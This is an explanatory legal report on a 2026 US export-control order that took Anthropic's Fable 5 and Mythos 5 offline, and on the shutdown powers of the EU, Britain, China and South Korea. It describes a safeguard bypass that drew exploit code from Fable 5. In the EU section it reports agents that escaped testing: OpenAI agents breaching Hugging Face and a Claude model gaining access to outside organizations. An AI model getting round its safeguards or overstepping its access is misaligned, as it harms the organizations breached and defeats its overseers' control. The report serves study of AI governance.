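Congress has not agreed on a shutdown law, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two frontier models offline using export controls, the rules on what American companies may send or reveal to foreigners. The order is the clearest test so far of whether a government can stop a model whose copies are stored in many places.

### From release to withdrawal

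Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models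 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A customer that later sued said Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Access came back in stages.

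| Date | Government's decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | None | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Licence required for all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Exemption for approved organizations | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| June 30 | Controls withdrawn | No customers until the next day | Approved US organizations |
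| July 1 | None | The public | Approved US organizations, with more partners to follow |

More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the approved list, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

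### What the government feared and what Anthropic found

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that the report had alarmed the administration, which sent the letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. In the account that Rozenshtein quotes, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that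 Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, which was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws the model found were minor and already known.

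Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from NVIDIA and Adobe, signed a letter supporting the company's position. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

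The tests don't resolve the government's larger worry, though. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model. A bypass that worked for many kinds of request could therefore give the public those abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found such a bypass, but thought someone eventually would. The danger was plausible, but the known evidence showed only a narrow bypass that gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

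The government's own testing further complicates its case. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July, he told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. For the technical assessment, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, that center tested both the original and the revised safeguards, including those in place when Lutnick sent the letter, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

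Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### How a letter about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

BIS normally controls exports by publicly listing items and the destinations for which they need a licence. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, effective immediately. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy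 departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, which the law firm's client note Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence for any item the regulations cover. There must be an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence users, or serve their purposes, in countries such as China and Russia.
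- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Neither provision fits a worldwide ban well. The military-intelligence rule concerns named countries, but the letter also covered users in Canada and Japan. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. For the emerging-technology provision, the law requires an interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had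 completed these steps and, if not, on what grounds it had skipped them.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company in California reveals controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to Brazil. The rule covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents (green card holders), such as an engineer on a temporary work visa.

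Because of this rule, an order about foreigners stopped the models for Americans too. The letter covered foreigners in the United States as well as users abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship or immigration status, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. The letter didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, and a developer that had already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving them. A future order might therefore have a smaller effect. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship.

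### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The first question in the legal case against the order is whether the licence requirement covers ordinary use of a model. When a person in Toronto types a request, a server somewhere runs the model and sends back text. The requirement applies only if the regulations control the model and this exchange counts as exporting or releasing it.

The government's legal case is strongest for model weights. The regulations cover "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A ban on sending the weights abroad, or on letting foreign engineers at Anthropic handle them, would therefore be fairly easy to defend.

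Lutnick's letter had some novel features. It named the models rather than their weights, and Mayer Brown notes that it never identified the other items that the models were supposedly required for. The outgoing Biden administration had issued a clearer rule in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The department could still send the letter to Anthropic because the military-intelligence provision covers any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it has its own entry on the list. But the rescission left the department without a published definition of the models it considered dangerous.

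Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might qualify for an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Fable 5 had many users, but they received its answers, not the software. The exception seems much better suited to an open-weight model.

Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the ban on their access depends on whether using a model remotely "releases" it. BIS had addressed similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarizes. In 2009, BIS decided that a company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce and send abroad. In 2011, it added that such a company needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data. In the most relevant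 opinion, from 2014, it concluded that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it have not received an export of that software.

A Claude user is in nearly the same position as the customers in the 2014 opinion. The opinions are specific to their facts, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules, but the cloud industry has relied on them for years and they were still on the bureau's website in June. BIS took a similar position in a 2016 rule, explaining that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology.

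The regulations also distinguish source code, which programmers write and people can read, from object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but sharing object code there isn't. Weights are closer to object code, since they are numbers for a machine to process. Someone who only exchanges messages with a model receives even less than object code, because they never get a copy of the program.

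### What Congress and later rules imply

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licenses when foreigners use controlled items over a network. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centers. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" in such cases. In March, the bill was before the Senate Banking Committee.

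Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims, and only one chamber has passed this bill. If it became law, the government's position would be far stronger. The bill's definition covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item from a different location, provided the commerce secretary finds a serious risk. On its face, that would include a foreign student in Ohio using a server in Virginia.

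BIS acted on remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate. Its rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence requirement applies to the chips, so it leaves open whether a model's answer to a foreign user is an export.

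### The government's best reply

The government's most promising argument is that a developer can copy a model's abilities by using it heavily. In distillation, a developer sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way. If a rival can obtain much of what makes a model valuable without seeing its weights, the government could argue that access amounts to a slow release of the technology.

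Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat sharing object code as a deemed export. On this view, the possibility of extraction alone isn't enough. Distillation also leaves the copier with a different model and different weights, so the government would have to argue that the technology it controls is the model's abilities. The definition of "technology" as information makes that argument possible, but no court has accepted it for an AI model.

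Rozenshtein also suggests treating individual answers as the export. Working code for a cyberattack could be information needed to develop or use hacking tools that the regulations already control. Such an answer plainly reaches the user, so nobody would need to argue about what "release" means. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, and the letter restricted the models as a whole. To justify a total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

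The government therefore probably had the authority to keep the weights from going abroad, but its authority to cut off foreign users was doubtful. Anthropic obeyed anyway because it faced criminal penalties and had about 90 minutes to comply, which was too little time to get a court ruling on what "release" means.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that relied on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

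Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud and that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the Berman Amendment protects models and their answers as informational materials.

A week later the government withdrew the controls. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, published at the end of July. No court ruled on whether remote access is an export, so the law remains uncertain for other developers and the department can make the same claim again.

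According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded three commitments Anthropic made in the settlement. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

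Members of Congress kept asking for rules. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration what standards it used to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict. In September, when asked whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Lutnick replied, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). That answer describes one company's relations with officials, so another developer couldn't use it to work out what the law requires.

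### What the order reached and what it would have missed

The location of the servers made almost no difference, because US export rules cover items of US origin wherever they are. The letter required a licence for exports from the United States, for "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a single country. On paper, it therefore covered weights already stored in Dublin as well as those in Texas.

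The government wrote to one company in San Francisco, which cut off access through its own services and its partners' clouds within hours. The government didn't need to know where any of the copies were, and no Irish or Japanese official had to agree. This is the route through the developer in the six-copy example.

Anthropic had to withdraw the models but did not have to delete their weights. The weights stayed in storage, so the company could reopen Fable 5 to the public the day after the controls ended. The letter also did not stop Anthropic from running both models for its American staff.

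A licence requirement restricts only what Anthropic sends or reveals after the order, so a copy already on another government's isolated network, like the hypothetical British one described earlier, would have kept running.

The order might not have covered an encrypted backup abroad either. Under a rule BIS adopted in 2016, storing unclassified technology in another country isn't an export if the owner uses end-to-end encryption that meets set standards and doesn't intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The export happens only when someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, gets the means to read the file. The developer in the earlier example could probably have left its encrypted drive in Norway without a licence, as long as only Americans in Texas had access to the keys.

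The order also did not restrict other developers' models. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, and foreign users could still use it while Fable 5 was offline. The export regulations cover some foreign-made products that contain enough American content or derive directly from American technology. BIS might try to apply them to a model that a foreign company trained with American tools, but it would need leverage over that company to enforce them.

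### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the stop by request

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the government what the new models could do, then limited the release at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability in the coming weeks, according to Mayer Brown, but complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

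The government made its request to OpenAI without invoking a statute or requiring a licence, so OpenAI and its customers had no order to challenge in court. The request also covered American customers, whom an export control can't directly cut off, and in that respect it went further than the text of the letter to Anthropic. It also disrupted OpenAI less, because nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6.

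A request works only if the developer agrees, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused. By the administration's account, Anthropic had turned down a request to pause before the order took its two models offline two weeks earlier. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

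## What the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea can order

In June 2026 the US government stopped Fable 5 everywhere by writing to one American company. No other government could count on stopping an American developer's model that way. Each has to use what it controls, which may be access to its customers, or the companies and buildings in its territory.

A government's power over its market applies to any company that sells there, and using it usually leads the company to withdraw from that country. Power over the company itself can extend to its servers abroad. A government with power over a building can stop every machine inside, but no others.

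| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | The market | In force |
| EU data protection law | A breach of the rules on personal data | Companies that serve people in the EU or process data through an EU office | The market or the EU office | In force, used in Italy |
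| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency that existing law can't handle in time | Anyone in Britain | The building | In force |
| Britain's "last-resort" clause | An AI-related security failure that poses a catastrophic risk | Data center operators and, in the later version, AI providers | The building and, in the later version, the market | Proposed |
| China's generative AI rules | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | Providers that serve the public in mainland China | The market | In force |
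| South Korea's emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Developers, providers and users | The service | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A breach of certain safety duties | AI businesses whose activities affect Korea | The market | In force |

### How the EU can take a model off its market

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

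The Commission publishes the current text of the main provisions online. *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers restrictions and withdrawals, and *Article 101* covers fines. A full case would go through five steps:

1. The AI Office talks to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such talks as "a first tool of choice".
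2. The Commission formally requests documents and information.
3. If the answers don't show whether the developer complies, or if there may be a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives.
4. The Commission can request that the developer meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

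The Commission can skip some of these steps. It may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 doesn't set that condition for a withdrawal. If the developer offers commitments during the talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model may ask for access to its weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it and to everything the developer's own employees can see. They may also make the developer turn off logs that would record the officials' activity. The access could show them where one copy of the model runs, but they need only one copy for testing, so they wouldn't necessarily learn about the others.

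Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can stop a model. Perez reads Article 93 as letting the Commission require a developer to withdraw one. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Scannell is right that the Commission has no means of withdrawing a model itself, but a developer that refuses an order to do so breaks the law. The fine could reach €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover, and some companies might pay that to stay on the market.

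The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. In those cases, the Commission can order interim measures after a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act, including keeping a model off the market.

This is an order rather than a request, but a developer could challenge its legal basis. The Act authorizes the Commission to write detailed rules on evaluations and fines, but none of the three articles mentions interim measures. The developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power lawmakers never granted. Article 101 also doesn't list defying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying breach.

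An ordinary fine takes much longer. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel or change the fine.

Politics may slow the Commission further. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a law other than the AI Act, according to The Next Web. Before its AI Act powers took effect, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June.

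### Why a recall leaves the copy in Texas running

Under *Article 2*, the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Commission can therefore fine a Delaware company, but the restrictions it can request concern the European market.

The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A developer could therefore satisfy a withdrawal request by blocking its EU customers while the copy in Texas kept serving everyone else.

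Article 3 defines a recall as a measure to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A recall could oblige a developer to disable a copy it had delivered to a European customer. However, the definition covers only AI systems that organizations have received for their own use, and the Act does not define recall separately for models. The copy in Texas never left the developer, so a recall would not cover it.

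The AI Act probably doesn't cover a copy in Ireland that serves only customers in Canada and Brazil, if the developer offers the model nowhere in the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model is on the EU market once someone first makes it available there commercially, whether or not users pay. Running a model on an Irish server for customers outside the EU doesn't seem to meet that test.

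The answer could change if the Canadian customers used the model to make decisions about people in the EU. The Act covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules on models to internal uses that affect people's rights there. If the developer also sold the model to Europeans, it would have to meet all the usual obligations, but a withdrawal would still affect only European customers.

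National authorities have stronger powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Perez notes that if a high-risk system breaks the rules, an authority must give the company at most fifteen working days to correct or remove it, and must act itself if the company doesn't. An authority could use this power to shut down a hiring tool that runs on Claude, but Claude itself would keep running. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so authorities couldn't use it to stop a copy of a model on a classified military network.

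### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers arose from the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and a similar incident at Anthropic, where a Claude model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In early September MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. By then another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models had emerged, this one targeting a German website.

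OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On October 9 the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control. The panel's warnings can prompt an evaluation.

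*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because OpenAI's agents ran on unreleased models. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended setting, and an accidental escape hardly fits that description.

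The Commission made a different argument to MLex, that using a model internally might already count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has similarly argued that the Act covers a model once its developer builds it into internal systems. The Commission's guidance is narrower, covering internal use only if a service for outsiders depends on that use or the use affects people's rights in the EU. A test of hacking skills serves no customer, but breaking into a company that holds Europeans' personal data might affect their rights, so the Commission's case may depend on whose data the agents reached.

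Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each incident separately "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption covered such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues that nobody should read the Act as leaving escaped agents unregulated.

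Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will have little power over an unreleased model. A withdrawal would have no effect because the model has no European customers. The Commission could fine the developer and perhaps block a later release in the EU, but the developer could keep using the model in its California offices.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has used data protection law to force AI services out of its market. Under the GDPR, a national authority can ban a company from processing personal data, which a chatbot can hardly avoid doing when it answers people.

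On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about OpenAI's legal right to train on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. During the block, ChatGPT kept working in the rest of the EU, and Italians could still reach it through a VPN, which made them appear to be in another country.

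In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, so the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model.

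Both orders were withdrawals, and neither required anyone to stop a server outside Italy. Data protection law could go as far as deletion. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that a regulator might order a developer to erase a model it had trained on unlawfully processed personal data. The regulator would still need the developer's cooperation to find and erase the copies abroad.

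### Britain's emergency powers and the "last-resort" clause

Britain had no binding AI law as of July 2026, according to Perez, so ministers would have to rely on general powers. The broadest is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law can't deal with it in time. These regulations can ban activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days at most.

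Officials could use such regulations to close a data center or destroy its drives, which would delete the copies there, but they would have no power over copies abroad. The government would also have to show that nothing milder would work. It has been reluctant to use the Act, and in 2020 it asked Parliament for a separate coronavirus law instead.

Britain's 2018 network-security rules are less useful for a shutdown. They let regulators inspect and fine cloud companies and operators of essential services, but the rules are meant to keep those services running.

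The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the 2018 rules and apply them to data centers. Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give companies directions for national security purposes. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, wanted a more explicit power. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets out the proposal, which had 11 other sponsors, including Conservatives, on June 3, 2026. It would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centers or of the AI systems they run. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

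- Something had compromised an important network or information system.
- An AI system had caused this or contributed to it.
- The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The bill went to the House of Lords without this clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

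The Commons version placed duties on data center operators. The Lords version also covers companies that offer AI systems to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. It drops the requirement that a data center use or deploy the system, although the explanatory note still mentions data centers. As worded, a minister could direct an American developer to stop a model that British users reach from abroad. Enforcing that direction against a company with no British assets would be as difficult as collecting Ofcom's fine from 4chan.

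Both versions would require operators to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and fix the problem before restarting. The minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days, and the High Court could overturn some enforcement measures or award compensation.

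The Lords version sets a prison term of up to two years for operators that lack the equipment or skip the exercises, but it doesn't expressly make it a crime to ignore a shutdown direction. Ministers would have to create that offence in the regulations. Neither version mentions the weights, so a shutdown would leave the files in storage.

Britain may not need the clause if Part 4 passes, because a national security direction to a data center operator might achieve much the same result. The clause would add the exercises, the report to Parliament and the possibility of compensation. It would also settle whether ministers have power over AI services, which the rest of the bill leaves unclear. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes chatbots.

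In mid-August 2026, peers were still submitting amendments for the bill's Grand Committee stage. A single objection defeats an amendment at that stage, so a disputed clause normally has to wait for a later vote.

### What Chinese regulators can suspend

China has more detailed powers to stop AI services, but Perez observes that lawmakers designed them mainly to control information. The Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

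Rules from 2026 on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can suspend user registration and, if the provider won't correct the problem, order it to end the service. Like withdrawals, these orders apply to the service and don't require anyone to erase the weights.

China's Cybersecurity Law is broader. It lets authorities order companies to suspend business or close websites over certain violations. During a major security incident, they can restrict communications in a particular area, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. That would cut a data center off from its users, although the machines inside could keep running.

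Regulators can also have a foreign AI service blocked if it breaks the rules. This would make little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their models in mainland China.

China's rules on data exports could keep weights from leaving the country. Companies need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and regulators decide whether weights fall into that category. A separate rule forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Neither rule would stop anyone from using a copy already in Singapore.

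If a Chinese company served only foreigners from that copy in Singapore, the Interim Measures wouldn't apply either. The Chinese government would have to act through the company, as the US government did with Anthropic. China's treatment of the Manus founders suggests that an office abroad would not deter it. A company whose engineers and passwords are in Beijing would probably obey an order to switch off its foreign servers, even if the legal basis was unclear.

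### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has, on paper, the most direct power of the four to stop an AI system. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The request can go to the developer, provider or user of a service, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Korean officials could therefore tell a hospital in Seoul to stop using a dangerous system even if the developer was in California and refused to help.

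The science minister can recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown function but can't require it under this article, so an agency might request a shutdown from a company that has no quick way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because the whole central government shares it and no dedicated body runs it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of certain AI systems to manage risks and respond to accidents. If the minister investigates and finds that an operator has violated these duties, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. Because the investigation must come first, this power is better suited to a company that neglects safety than to a system that is already doing harm. The law applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, but the maximum fine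 is only 30 million won (about $20,000). Its only reference to the older emergency shutdown is a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Japan's AI law of 2025 contains no power to order a halt, so Japanese officials would need a different law to stop the copy in the six-copy example. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets authorities require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

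### Stopping the copy in Ireland

Britain, China and South Korea could restrict the service in their own countries, but that wouldn't stop the Irish copy in the six-copy example, which runs on an American cloud company's machines. The European Commission's power is limited in much the same way, even though those machines are in the EU. If it ordered the model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could still serve Canadians from Dublin.

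Irish officials can physically reach the machines, but the AI Act doesn't authorize them to enter a data center and switch off a general-purpose model. Data protection law might be more useful. The GDPR covers processing by a company's establishment in the EU even if the people whose data it handles live elsewhere. If the cloud company's Irish subsidiary processes the requests and Ireland's Data Protection Commission finds a breach of data protection law, the commission could order the subsidiary to stop, and the copy would go offline for Canadians too. If the model was dangerous but handled personal data lawfully, Ireland would have to use its criminal or emergency laws instead.

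## Data embassies and weights held under immunity

A host state's strongest power over a copy of a model's weights is its officials' ability to enter the building, but the state can give up that power by treaty. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to keep its police out of a room for Estonian government servers. The room became the first data embassy, a space in one country's data center where another state's data is held under treaty-based immunity. Luxembourg's data embassies hold state records and backups, but some governments and companies now want to run AI in similar places.

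### Why Estonia wanted copies of its registers abroad

Estonia has no paper version of its laws, its land registry or other key records, so destroying the data would destroy the records. In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The country lost no data, but the attacks strengthened the case for keeping copies abroad. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Data Embassies*, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 raised the question of what would happen to the records in a military crisis. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Taimar Peterkop, then head of Estonia's Information System Authority, said the country was too small to keep everything at home.

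*Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports that diplomats at first carried hard drives of state data to Estonian embassies. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects embassy buildings and archives, but it was unclear whether that protection would cover a server room in a commercial data center. Ian Walden, a law professor in London, told Microsoft that the convention could be read that way, but that its enforceability was "somewhat doubtful". Laura Kask, a lawyer for the Estonian government, said Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out.

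The two governments therefore wrote their own rules. The preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* calls the deal "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention, but describes the convention as insufficient for hosting data. The notes to Luxembourg's ratification bill, *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), state more directly that the data center is not legally an embassy and that the convention does not apply to the agreement.

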